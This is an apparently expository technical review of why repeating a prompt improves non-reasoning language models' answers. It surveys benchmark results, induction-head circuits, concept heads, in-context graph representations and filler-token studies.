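Leviathan and colleagues repeated the whole prompt, including the instructions, and told the models not to reason. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. The seven benchmarks were three multiple-choice sets, two sets of maths problems and two list tasks they designed themselves. They ran each multiple-choice set with the question first and with the options first, which makes ten comparisons per model and 70 in total.

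To compare one copy with two, they used McNemar's test, which looks only at the questions that one prompt got right and the other got wrong. If b questions were right only with repetition and c only without it, the test is based on

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

If repetition made no difference, b and c would differ only by chance and z would usually be close to zero. Leviathan and colleagues counted a result as a win or a loss when p was below 0.1, meaning z was above about 1.64 or below about −1.64. Repetition won 47 comparisons and lost none, with no significant difference in the other 23.

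If repetition had no effect, about 10 percent of the comparisons would still pass this threshold, giving about 3.5 wins and 3.5 losses. The comparisons are not independent because they share models and questions, but this dependence is unlikely to explain 47 wins and no losses. Padding the prompt with dots to the same length did not improve performance, so the longer input doesn't explain the result either.

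The total number of wins depends on the choice of tasks. In 21 of the comparisons, the options came before the question, and Leviathan and colleagues expected repetition to help more there. Another 14 used the list tasks, which they designed to show that repetition is useful. Even if repetition won all 35 of these, at least 12 of its wins must have come from the other 35 comparisons, where chance would give about two. So repetition also helped with ordinary prompts, but possibly in only a third of those comparisons.

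### Options before the question

In one of the multiple-choice questions, the model must identify which of four combinations is a mixture and not a compound. When the options come first, the model processes "oxygen and nitrogen in air" before any mention of mixtures. When the prompt is repeated, the same words in the second copy come after the question in the first, so their representations can reflect the question.

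As expected, the gains were larger with the options first. The paper shows most of its scores only in charts, which MacCormick read to estimate the scores in *Summary of Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, written for a university course. By his rough reading, all seven models improved on the elementary science questions of OpenBookQA with the options first, typically from about 80 to 90 percent. With the question first, only three improved significantly, for instance from 92 to 95 percent. His summary also has the wrong name for the benchmark's first author.

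Repeating a prompt that puts the options before the question gives the sequence options, question, options, question. The second copy of the options now follows the question, as in a question-first prompt, so part of the gain comes from undoing an unhelpful order. Putting the question first in a single copy might achieve much the same gain without the extra input.

*Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) tested how prompt order affects accuracy by giving 21 open models multiple-choice questions about a passage. The models averaged 69.26 percent when the passage came first and 54.54 percent when it came last, which was about as low as with no passage. The answer position could attend to the passage in both orders, but the options could attend to it only when it came first. The models could still repeat the options accurately when the passage came last, so the drop was not due to forgetting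 the options. BERT and similar models, which have no causal mask, scored almost the same in both orders.

When the options came before the passage, repeating only the options after it raised the score from 54.54 to 62.76, which recovers 56 percent of the loss from putting the options first. Ok and Lee also tested the passage-first order with the options blocked from attending to the passage. The score fell to 42.46, well below the 54.54 for the options-first order, so blocking attention probably does some additional harm.

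### Finding a name in a list

The largest gain that Leviathan and colleagues quote is on NameIndex, which gives the model 50 names and then asks for the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite got 21.33 percent right with one copy of the prompt and 97.33 percent with two. By MacCormick's reading, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from about 80 to 95 percent and Claude 3 Haiku from 5 to 50. Their other task, MiddleMatch, lists 40 entries with many repeats and asks which name appears right between two others.

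In both tasks the list comes before the question, so when the model first processes the names, nothing indicates which of them will matter. In the second copy of the prompt, every name comes after the first copy's question, so the representation of the 25th name could include the information that it is the one to report.

The second copy also gives the model another chance to work out each name's place in the list, and it puts the answer in two places where the last position can attend to it. Putting the question before a single copy of the list could separate these explanations, because the names could then attend to the question without any repetition. Leviathan and colleagues did not try this, but they found that three copies often do much better than two on these tasks. Access to the question can't fully explain that improvement, because the names in the second copy already have it. Names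 in a third copy can also attend to representations that the model computed with access to the question, and they get more processing.

### Why the gain shrinks with step-by-step reasoning

When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, repeating the prompt improved results in 5 of 28 comparisons, worsened them in 1 and made no significant difference in the other 22. Chance alone would produce 1.4 improvements and 1.4 declines on average. If the comparisons were independent, five or more improvements would occur by chance about 1 time in 85, so repetition may still help slightly.

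Their explanation is that reasoning often starts by repeating parts of the prompt. This makes sense because each token a model writes becomes part of its context, so a restated question is a second copy that comes after the whole prompt.

*Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) found that models copy a lot of the prompt into their written reasoning. It measured the share of three-word sequences in the reasoning that came directly from the prompt. On maths problems embedded in about 8,000 tokens of text, the share ranged from 20.0 percent for Claude to 43.7 percent for Qwen3.5-9B. With 64,000 tokens, it reached 70.8 percent for Qwen-3.5-Plus. These figures don't show that the reasoning contains a full second copy of the prompt, because a model can copy one sentence many times and never restate the rest. The paper treats the copying as a fault and trains models to do less of it.

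Repeating a question can help even when a model reasons before answering, which doesn't fit well with the idea that restating the prompt makes repetition unnecessary. On a set of questions about dates, Xu and colleagues found that repetition raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 8.67 points both with and without a reasoning prompt. They also found that ChatGPT copied more of the question into its reasoning when the prompt included it twice.

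More evidence against the explanation comes from a company that sells a platform for building with language models. Akhmedova, in *Copy-Pasting Your Prompt Twice Makes LLMs Smarter*, switched reasoning on and off for two models and measured the change from a baseline with neither reasoning nor repetition:

| Model and task | Reasoning only | Repetition only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, NameIndex | −5 | +71 | +70 |
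| GPT-5.4, NameIndex | +5 | +53 | +53 |
| DeepSeek V3, MiddleMatch | +2 | +25 | +25 |
| GPT-5.4, MiddleMatch | +21 | +49 | +35 |

Repetition can improve answers even when reasoning is switched on. It raised DeepSeek V3's NameIndex score by 75 points and GPT-5.4's by 48 in that setting, although Akhmedova concludes that users should pick one or the other because reasoning adds nothing to repetition on these tasks. Either these models did not restate the list while reasoning, or restating it did not help. All the models were also told not to reason, which may have kept their reasoning short.

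Reasoning could also reduce the benefit of repetition without restating anything. Every token the model writes can attend to the whole prompt, so the model can connect the facts to the question over many steps, while a model answering directly has to do so at a single position. Ok and Lee give this explanation for their finding that putting the passage last lowered scores by 7.47 points when models reasoned step by step, compared with 14.72 points when they didn't. But the reasoning scores were lower in both orders, and the paper calculated them differently. As a share of the score above the 25 percent expected from guessing, the loss fell from 33 to 23 percent, so reasoning removed less of the problem than it appears to from the raw scores.

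Alternatively, reasoning may raise accuracy and leave repetition fewer errors to fix. Researchers could test whether restating the question matters by asking models to reason without quoting it and checking whether the gain from repetition returns.

### Results on newer models

The models that Leviathan and colleagues tested are now old. Independent tests published since their study mostly find smaller gains, and some find losses.

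Widjaja and colleagues included full repetition as a baseline for a cheaper method. It raised the average of Qwen2.5-3B over seven benchmarks from 66.9 to 68.5, but not every score went up:

| Benchmark | One copy | Two copies |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 79.8 | 82.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 76.6 | 78.0 |
| MMLU | 62.5 | 60.3 |
| MedQA | 47.5 | 51.0 |
| SciQ | 90.3 | 92.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 27.8 | 27.3 |
| GSM8K | 84.2 | 87.3 |

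The full MMLU test has about 14,000 questions on school and professional subjects, so a loss of 2.2 points is too large to be due to chance. The score of Gemma 4-E4B, a 2026 model, also fell, from 74.0 to 72.9, while Llama 3.2's rose slightly, from 54.1 to 54.8. The models could write up to 1,000 tokens per answer (3,000 on GSM8K), so their answers were not strictly direct. This may have made some of the gains smaller, but it wouldn't explain the losses.

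The same researchers tested Qwen2.5-3B on RULER, a set of tasks with long inputs. Repetition added 1.5 points at 4,000 tokens and 2.3 at 8,000, but nothing at 16,000. They suggest the drawbacks of a very long input can cancel the benefit.

In *Replay Before You Reply* (2026), repeating the prompt gained 3.09 points on average with an instruction to answer directly, but only 0.67 with the default prompt. *mmPISA-bench* (2026), which covers school exam questions in 43 languages, found that repetition helped a GPT model that was not reasoning but did not help Claude Haiku. The paper calls this consistent with Leviathan and colleagues, but they reported an improvement for every model they tested, including Claude 3 Haiku.

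Akhmedova's test covered the widest range of newer models, 13 in all, among them Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. These are the average changes from one extra copy:

| Benchmark | Models with reasoning off | Models with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| NameIndex | +46.0 | +10.4 |
| MiddleMatch | +24.2 | +5.1 |
| GSM8K | +6.1 | +4.2 |
| MATH | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| OpenBookQA | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| ARC | +0.2 | −0.7 |

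The list tasks again gained the most, and ordinary science questions hardly changed. The two columns cover different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference. Across all versions of repetition, Akhmedova counted 100 significant gains and 15 significant losses in 170 comparisons. Thirteen of the losses were on models that reason.

Those counts are hard to reconcile with runs of 100 questions each. She lists a three-point drop on ARC, or three questions, as a significant loss. Even if no question changed in the other direction (b = 0, c = 3), z would be −1.73, short of the −1.96 that her threshold of p < 0.05 requires. The large gains on the lists don't depend on such borderline cases.

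### When to expect a gain

Repeating a prompt is most likely to help when the model answers without reasoning first and the question comes after the material it applies to. The clearest case is a long list followed by a question, and another is a multiple-choice prompt that puts the options before the question. If the question comes first, the score may rise by a few points, stay the same, or fall slightly. Repetition can change little when the model already gets nearly everything right or lacks the knowledge to answer. Reasoning usually reduces the benefit, although the list results suggest that it doesn't always remove it.

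Even a large gain in accuracy doesn't show that the second copy has better token representations. On NameIndex, the 25th name might have the same representation in both copies and simply be easier to find the second time. Ok and Lee tested representations more directly, in an experiment without repetition. They ran each question with the passage first and with the passage last, then replaced the options' middle- and later-layer representations in the passage-last run with those from the passage-first run. This recovered 6.0 of the 14.7 points of accuracy lost by putting the passage last, so better representations of the options can improve the answer.

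## How does the second copy find and use the first?

Ding and colleagues found that blocking the second copy's access to the first made embeddings much worse, so models do use that access. But when a prompt of a thousand tokens appears twice, each position in the second copy can attend to at least a thousand others, few of them relevant. One way models find the right place is the induction circuit, which researchers have worked out in detail. It finds where the current word occurred before and copies the word that came next.

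### The induction circuit

The circuit consists of two attention heads in different layers. When the input is again "The bank was steep" given twice, the second "bank" is at position 6, and the model should predict "was" next.

In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the previous token and copies that token's identity. At position 3, this records in the vector for "was" that the token before it was "bank".

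In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from "bank" at position 6 and keys from the marks. The query matches the key at position 3, where the mark is "bank", so the softmax gives that position most of the weight. The head then copies "was" from position 3 into the vector at position 6, which makes "was" a more likely next token.

The induction head therefore attends to the word after the earlier "bank", not to that "bank" itself. When a text of n tokens appears twice, the head attends n − 1 positions back, which is three positions here.

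The two heads can't work in the same layer, because the key at position 3 can include "bank" only if attention has already moved that information from position 2. Consistent with this, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports that induction heads occur in models with two layers but not in models with one.

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behavior on a random sequence of tokens that appears twice. At each token in the second copy, the head has to attend to the token that came next in the first copy and raise that token's score. The tokens are random so that the model can't predict them from word combinations it learned in training.

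They followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared early and quite suddenly, just as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later tokens. Switching the heads off in small models removed much of this ability. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the mechanism in large models as more complex, but with the same core principle.

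Olsson and colleagues also hypothesised that induction heads explain most in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input without further training. Researchers are still examining that broader claim, for example in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Sahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2026). Work with repeated prompts relies only on the narrower finding that models have heads that copy from an earlier occurrence.

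### GPT-2 and people reading the same passage again

In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) looked for these heads using ordinary language. A hundred people read passages from spoken stories one word at a time and occasionally guessed the next word. Each passage appeared two to four times in a row. GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, predicted the same words.

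On the first presentation, people and GPT-2 tended to get the same words right. For one passage, the correlation between their accuracies was 0.87. This correlation fell to 0.24 on the second presentation and 0.05 on the third, because people improved only modestly each time while GPT-2 was nearly perfect after one presentation.

The attention weights showed where GPT-2 got the words. For a 65-word passage, some heads attended 64 positions back, where an induction head should attend. In the third presentation, they also attended 129 positions back, to the same place in the first presentation. This pattern appeared abruptly at layer 6 and continued in every later layer.

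To make the model more like people, Vaidya and colleagues added a recency bias to the attention scores in one layer, with the size of the bias depending on how many positions back (k) a token was:

B(k) = α · k^(−exp β)

They chose this form because human memory also fades roughly as a power of time. They fitted α and β for each head to people's accuracy on one passage and tested the fit on the other four.

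With the bias in layer 6, the correlation with people rose by about 0.2 on later presentations and fell by about 0.03 on the first. But the model also became worse at predicting ordinary text, with its perplexity on stories without repetition rising by more than 40 percent. Putting the bias in layer 9 was a better compromise, as it raised perplexity by only about 15 percent.

A bias in any layer made GPT-2's predictions more like people's, even in layers before the sixth, where induction attention had not yet appeared. The result therefore doesn't show that the induction heads alone gave GPT-2 its advantage. Vaidya and colleagues suggest that changes in early layers may alter the inputs to the induction heads, or that the model has other ways of retaining information about the passage.

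### When one matching word is not enough

Induction is harder when a word occurs more than once in the text itself. Suppose the text is "the river bank flooded the savings bank", and the model has just reached "bank" in the second copy:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | the | river | bank | flooded | the | savings | bank | the | river | bank |

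The next word should be "flooded". But positions 4 and 8 both immediately follow "bank", so a head that matches only one token gives them equal weight and makes "the" as likely as "flooded".

Matching two tokens solves the problem, because only position 4 comes after "river bank". The mark at position 4 then has to include "river" as well as "bank". It can, because "bank" at position 3 has already attended to "river", and the previous-token head may copy some of that context along with the token. If the longer match adds 3 to the attention score of position 4, its weight rises from 0.5 to

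e³ / (e³ + 1) ≈ 0.95

The definition that Olsson and colleagues use allows for this, since it lets a head match recent tokens as well as the current one.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the problem is common in ordinary text, where words like "the", "San" and "New" can have many different continuations. The researchers switched off all the induction heads in three models and tested them on synthetic sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted no better than chance. The model with 3 billion did much worse than before but still better than chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

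A longer match doesn't help when the text repeats one token many times, because in a long run of the letter "a", for example, almost every "a" has the same tokens around it. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Copying Under Repetition* that frontier models copy random strings almost perfectly but often stop too early or go on too long when a string contains long runs of one letter.

Changing the attention weights within such a run doesn't help. If every token in it has the same value vector v, and the weights add up to 1, the head's output is

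α₁v + α₂v + … + αₙv = v

whatever the weights are. Guo and colleagues designed a small model that avoids this by copying according to position. Each position attends to a marker at the start of its own copy, and the vector it gets back is rotated by an angle that depends on the distance to the marker. Each head's rotation repeats after a prime number of positions, so the angle gives the remainder when the distance is divided by that prime.

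Dividing a distance of 37 by the primes 5, 7, 11 and 13 leaves the remainders 2, 2, 4 and 11. No other distance below 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 gives the same four remainders. The next layer can then match positions that are equally far into the two copies, whatever tokens they contain.

Models trained with this design copied almost perfectly up to a length of about 5,005. Just beyond that length, accuracy dropped sharply on random and moderately repetitive strings, which suggests that the models had learned to use the rotations. But the researchers built this mechanism, so its success doesn't show that deployed models copy by position.

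Ordinary prose rarely contains such runs, but lists can cause a milder version of the problem. In the MiddleMatch task, one name can match several places, and the model needs the neighbouring names or the position to distinguish them.

### Copying tokens and copying concepts

An induction head that copies one token at a time works as well on nonsense as on meaningful text. If the second copy retrieved only the spelling of the first, repetition would do little to improve the model's representation of the text's meaning. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that models have both token induction heads, which copy single tokens, and concept induction heads, which copy whole words or names.

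The researchers found these heads using words that take up several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They gave the model a random sequence twice, with the word at the end of each copy, and recorded each head's output just before the word began in the second copy. They then inserted this output into a run where the first copy contained different random tokens, and checked whether "ax" became more likely after "w". Because "ax" comes two tokens after the recorded position, a head that raises its probability probably carries information about the whole word.

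Across four models, concept heads were mostly in the early-to-middle layers, while token heads were more scattered and more common in late layers. The two kinds also attend to different tokens. When Llama 2 was about to copy "windowpane", which splits into "window", "p" and "ane", the token heads attended to "window" and the concept heads to "ane". Because of the causal mask, "ane" is the only one of the three tokens that can hold information about the whole word.

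The researchers then disabled the highest-ranking heads of each kind in Llama 2, by replacing their outputs with an average, and tested the model on lists of words:

| Task | Token heads disabled | Concept heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translations, synonyms and antonyms | Little change | Accuracy drops |

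The model can still copy English words after either change because it can use either route. The results were similar for Llama 3 and OLMo 2, but less clear for Pythia, which had much less training.

With 32 token heads disabled, Llama 2 paraphrased sentences when it should have copied them. A sentence that began "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" became "I have reread my comments on his lines". Llama 3 turned a Python loop into a list comprehension, a more compact equivalent.

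Concept heads also seem to carry meaning independently of language. In one test, researchers prompted Llama 2 to translate the Spanish word for "child" into Italian. They then copied the concept heads' outputs from this prompt into a second prompt for translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child".

The second copy can therefore retrieve both spelling and meaning. But the concept heads that Feucht and colleagues describe retrieve the next word's meaning as the first copy represented it. At the second "The" in the doubled sentence, a concept head would attend to "bank" at position 2, where the representation is still ambiguous.

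### What copying does to the second copy's representations

Copying might even make the representations in the second copy less useful. The model predicts each next token from the final-layer vector at the current position, so that vector has to contain the prediction. The token after "bank" is hard to predict in the first copy, but in the second copy "was" is almost certain, and the induction heads add information about "was" to the vector for "bank". In some layers, that vector may then represent "was" more strongly than a fuller meaning of "bank".

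Induction also brings in very little of the later context. Besides the two heads of the circuit, some models have duplicate-token heads, which attend from a word to its own earlier occurrence. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) lists four of them. From "bank" at position 6, the three kinds of head attend to these words:

| Head | Attends to | What this can add |
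|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | "The" at position 5 | The word before, as in the first copy |
| Duplicate-token head | "bank" at position 2 | The same word, still without "steep" |
| Induction head | "was" at position 3 | The next word |

None of these heads attends to "steep", the word that determines the meaning of "bank". If "bank" at position 6 gets information from "steep", other heads must carry it.

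Copying could explain some of the evidence from embeddings, because the next word is a later word. In the "She loves summer" example, the query and its paraphrase both continue with "but", while the other sentence continues with "for". A head that copied only the next word would make the embeddings of "summer" more similar between the query and its paraphrase.

The test in which the wrong answer repeated the query's whole opening is much harder to explain. If every position added only the next word, the average over the sentence would contain almost the same words in almost the same proportions, so the shared opening would count for as much as before. Yet the second copy's embeddings did well on this test.

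Vaidya and colleagues showed which layers of GPT-2 attend to the earlier passage. They left the changes in the model's internal states to future work, and attention weights don't show what the vectors contain afterwards. The token heads that Feucht and colleagues found in late layers are consistent with the idea that those layers hold the copied word, but the study didn't test how well those layers represent the current word's meaning.

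Copying doesn't remove all the other information from the second copy's representations, though. They did better than a single copy's on the Word-in-Context test, with each taken at its best layer. They also did better as embeddings in Springer and colleagues' work, even at the final layer, where the next-token prediction should be strongest.

*Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026), a study that matches brain recordings to representations in Llama 3.1, uses layer 20 of 32 instead of the final layer because the final layer "presumably" has more to do with the next token. The choice of layer doesn't test this assumption.

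A direct test would use a probe at every layer of the second copy to measure how accurately the sense of "bank" can be read from its vector, and the logit lens to measure how strongly that vector predicts "was". Published results that track both are hard to find. Even a strong prediction of "was" wouldn't mean that the sense of "bank" had disappeared, because one vector can hold both in different directions.

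### Does repeated exposure reorganise representations?

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, claim that a model reorganises its representations of familiar words when they appear often enough in a new pattern. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a four-by-four grid and generated a random walk across it, so that each word was a grid neighbour of the one before. Llama 3.1 8B received only this sequence, which repeated individual words rather than a whole text, and had to predict a valid next step.

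The researchers averaged each word's recent representations and used principal component analysis to plot the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. With enough context, the plot looked like the grid. In a similar experiment with words in a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest. Around layer 26, they were on opposite sides, as in the ring.

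To measure the match, they added up the squared distances between the average representations of neighbouring words:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², over all neighbouring pairs i and j

This quantity, the Dirichlet energy, is low when neighbours have similar representations. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first learns the structure, which then allows it to make valid predictions.

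When the days of the week were put in a new order, the usual order remained in the two strongest directions and the new one appeared in the third and fourth. Representations can therefore keep a familiar structure and add a new one from the context.

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, offers a simpler explanation. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours, so a model can make a valid prediction by copying any word that came after the current one before. It doesn't need a representation of the whole grid. Arditi tested this by switching off some of Llama's 1,024 attention heads and measuring the probability the model gave to valid next words:

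| Heads switched off | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | Below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |

Spreading the probability evenly over the 16 words would score about 0.20, so the model kept some ability in every condition. That could come from weaker induction heads outside the top 32 or from another mechanism.

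The grid was still visible in the plot when the top 32 induction heads were off, even though accuracy had fallen to 0.40. It lost its shape when the previous-token heads were off. Arditi proposes that these heads create the grid as a by-product, because they mix each word's vector with that of the word before it, which is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, the result is roughly

new eᵢ = eᵢ + the average of e over the neighbours of i

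Applying this step once to 16 random vectors was enough to make the plot show a grid.

Park and colleagues had rejected copying as an explanation because accuracy did not rise the way it would if the model were always right after a word had appeared once or twice. This rules out perfect copying, but an induction circuit that becomes more reliable as examples accumulate might still fit the results. Arditi's explanation also leaves it unclear why the grid becomes visible only after many tokens, since previous-token heads work from the start of the input.

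Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Belief or Circuitry?* that models both copy and learn the structure. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring of the same words and found each structure in a separate set of directions. They argue that simple copying would have blended the two. Running Arditi's mixing step on two graphs at once would be a good test of this.

Their other main result is less convincing. They took the vector at the last position of a walk on one graph and inserted it into a walk on the other. In late layers, this shifted predictions towards the first graph, even for neighbouring pairs that never occurred in the second walk. But those pairs could have occurred in the first walk, where induction heads could have copied them before the researchers took the vector. Their version of the Dirichlet energy also rose slightly with more context, from 0.785 to 0.828,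 although a closer match to the graph should lower it.

Arditi reproduced the geometry, as did Ransome (2026) in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found it in other models and then tested whether four open models could use it. The models reliably predicted valid words when they continued a walk directly. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and the next word had to come in the reply, although their representations matched the graph about equally well in both cases.

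The models also struggled to infer a rule, such as moving two squares down the grid, from examples, and scored about 40 percent on the four-by-four grid. When the prompt gave each word's coordinates, some scored above 75 percent, so difficulty with the rule can't explain the whole failure. Lepori and colleagues call the representations largely inert, meaning they contain the structure but the model can't reliably use it for a new task.

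Neighbour mixing would do little for a text given only twice. In a walk of 1,400 words, each of the 16 words occurs about 88 times on average, after several different neighbours. But when "The bank was steep" is given twice, both occurrences of "bank" follow "The", so mixing in the previous word adds nothing that the first copy didn't already have.

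## Would extra tokens help even if they repeated nothing?

Repeating a prompt doubles the number of positions the model processes before it answers. Each position has its own computation through all the layers, and the answer position can attend to every earlier position. Perhaps the benefit comes from this extra computation and not from the words in the second copy. If so, a row of dots of the same length would work just as well.

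Filler tokens, such as dots, are added tokens that carry no information about the problem. When placed after the question, they can attend to the whole prompt, so they have the same access to later words as a second copy. A dot may hold information about "bank" and "steep", but it isn't another occurrence of "bank", which a second copy would include. Comparing fillers with a second copy therefore tests whether added tokens have to repeat the text to help.

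### More width but no more depth

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) worked out in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that filler tokens let a model do more work in parallel (width) but don't allow a longer chain of steps that each need the previous result (depth). Information moves only upward through the layers, so a result computed at a dot in layer 20 is available to later positions only from layer 21 onwards. In a model with 60 layers, the whole chain therefore has to fit into those 60 layers, however many dots there are.

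Written reasoning adds depth because when a model writes an intermediate result such as "102", that token enters at the first layer and the next step can start from it. A dot also enters at the first layer, but it carries no intermediate result because it is the same whatever the model has just computed.

Pfau and colleagues state the limit using TC⁰, the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with a number of gates that grows polynomially with input length. A transformer that answers directly stays within this class, even with filler tokens. If the circuit for n tokens needs p(n) gates, adding q(n) fillers raises the number to p(n + q(n)). This is still a polynomial if p and q are, and the depth stays the same. A long enough chain of written reasoning can let a model solve problems outside the class, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a network.

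Fillers can still help with problems inside the class. One example is 3SUM, in which the model has to decide whether any three inputs add up to zero, adding each digit position separately and keeping only the last digit of each sum. The inputs 01, 10, 73 and 27 form six pairs, so the model could use six filler dots and add one pair at each. At the dot for 73 and 27 it gets 90, and in the next layer it can find that adding 10 gives 00. At the answer position, the model then only has to check whether there was a match at any dot.

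The researchers trained a four-layer Llama model with 34 million parameters on such problems. It reached 100 percent accuracy with filler dots. Without them, its accuracy fell as the inputs grew longer, even after five times as many training steps. But the model learned to use the dots only when some of its training examples included written-out pair sums. Examples in which each written step depended on the previous one didn't teach it to use the dots, because the dots are processed in parallel and can't carry out steps that must happen in order.

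The second task is closer to repetition. The model received a list of numbers with shifted digits and had to undo the shift, then count the pairs that add up to zero. Only the last token specified the shift. The filler was the list itself, repeated with dots in between. Accuracy was 94 percent with this filler, while models without it failed. Because the repeated numbers come after the token that specifies the shift, the model can process them with the shift already in context. The repetition also gives it extra computation, and the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

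These were tiny models trained for a single purpose. Pfau and colleagues cite tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, commercial models of the time, did no better with filler tokens than when they answered directly.

### Ordinary prompts padded with dots

Leviathan and colleagues found that repeating prompts improved the answers of seven models. To check whether length alone could explain this, they added dots after the question until the prompt was as long as the doubled one. The dots did not improve performance.

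After the dots, though, the padded prompt included an instruction to ignore them because they were irrelevant and to answer the question above. It gave no worked examples, so nothing in the prompt showed that dots normally come before an answer. The result shows that extra length isn't enough by itself, but the same dots might have helped more with a different prompt.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) used such a prompt in *Reading Between the Dots*. They put five worked examples before each question, and every example had fillers between its question and its answer. They chose tasks with clear intermediate results. In one-fact addition, the model might add a number to Mozart's age at death. In two-fact addition, it might add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. In the letter task, it might have to find the last letter of the capital of Haryana. A short version of the equation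 task is "If ab=51; da=2ab−21, what is 3da−79?", where the model has to compute 102, 81 and 243 before reaching 164.

| Task | Model | Accuracy without filler (%) | Accuracy with filler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 54 | 72 |
| Two-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 21.1 | 24.1 |
| Two-fact addition | Kimi K2 | 27.3 | 35.6 |
| Letter task | DeepSeek V3 | 61 | 70 |
| Letter task | Kimi K2 | 69 | 75 |
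| Equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31.1 | 61.0 |
| Equations | Kimi K2 | 18.4 | 36.4 |

The researchers tried a range of filler lengths and highlighted some of the better ones, which slightly favours the fillers. But on the equations, every length they tried gave a significant gain. Fillers placed before the question, where they can't attend to it, gave no significant gain, so a longer input alone isn't enough.

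Filler tokens can also make correct answers wrong. On two-fact addition, a filler of counting numbers fixed 135 of DeepSeek V3's 1,500 answers, but the reported p-value of about 0.0005 implies that roughly 85 others went from right to wrong.

### Why fillers help in one study and not in another

Both studies tested DeepSeek V3, so the choice of models can't fully explain why padding failed in one and helped in the other. The studies used different prompts and tasks, and a larger comparison suggests that both affect whether padding helps.

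Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models and 17 types of filler. Their main comparison gave the models ten worked examples and used the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. For ten of the models, the researchers could force an immediate answer. These are the changes in their accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | Nested arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
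|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +11.2 | +10.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.7 | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +8.7 | +4.8 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | −3.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.6 | +5.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | +0.2 | +4.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.6 | +3.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | −1.3 | −0.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.8 | +7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −2.9 | −0.1 |

With 1,000 problems per task, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the changes of two or three points may be chance. Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to gain 30 points on arithmetic, but it wrote out reasoning in about 90 percent of its answers. The researchers discarded those answers, and the remaining problems were probably easier.

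The effect depends on the task even for a single model. Kimi K2.5 gained nothing from fillers on nested arithmetic, but Brauer and colleagues found that fillers raised its accuracy on the equations from 31 to 46 percent. Fillers can't help a model that has almost no chance of solving the problem. Qwen3.5-397B scored zero on multiplication without worked examples, and no filler changed that. A model that is nearly always right has little to gain. Fillers seem most useful when a model can carry out each step but often fails to put the steps together. Many of the science questions that Leviathan and colleagues used depend more on recalling a fact than on combining several.

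The effect of filler also depends on whether the prompt includes worked examples. Baherwani and colleagues found that, at one filler length, 13 of the 17 filler types lowered Qwen3-235B's multiplication score when the prompt had no examples, while all 17 raised it when there were ten. The padding test by Leviathan and colleagues had no examples. At a length of 100 tokens, though, 12 of the 17 types tested by Baherwani and colleagues helped both with and without examples, so a lack of examples doesn't always prevent a gain.

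The effect of filler tokens depends on their content as well as their number. For DeepSeek V3 on one-fact addition, dots, numbers and the alphabet gave similar gains, but shuffling the numbers or letters lowered the score by about ten points. Counting was the best filler for Claude Opus 4.5 but had no effect on Qwen3-235B. With lists of animals or fruits as filler, Qwen3.5-397B fell from 90.6 percent to almost zero on multiplication because it stopped giving short answers and produced long outputs. A poor filler can therefore hide any benefit from the extra positions, so a failed padding test is weak evidence that the positions are useless.

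### What the filler positions contain

Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to examine what a model computes at the dots, which an increase in accuracy doesn't show. In two-fact addition with ten dots, the first number appeared most strongly at the early dots and the second number at later ones. When the answer was correct, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it was wrong, both numbers were usually present but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

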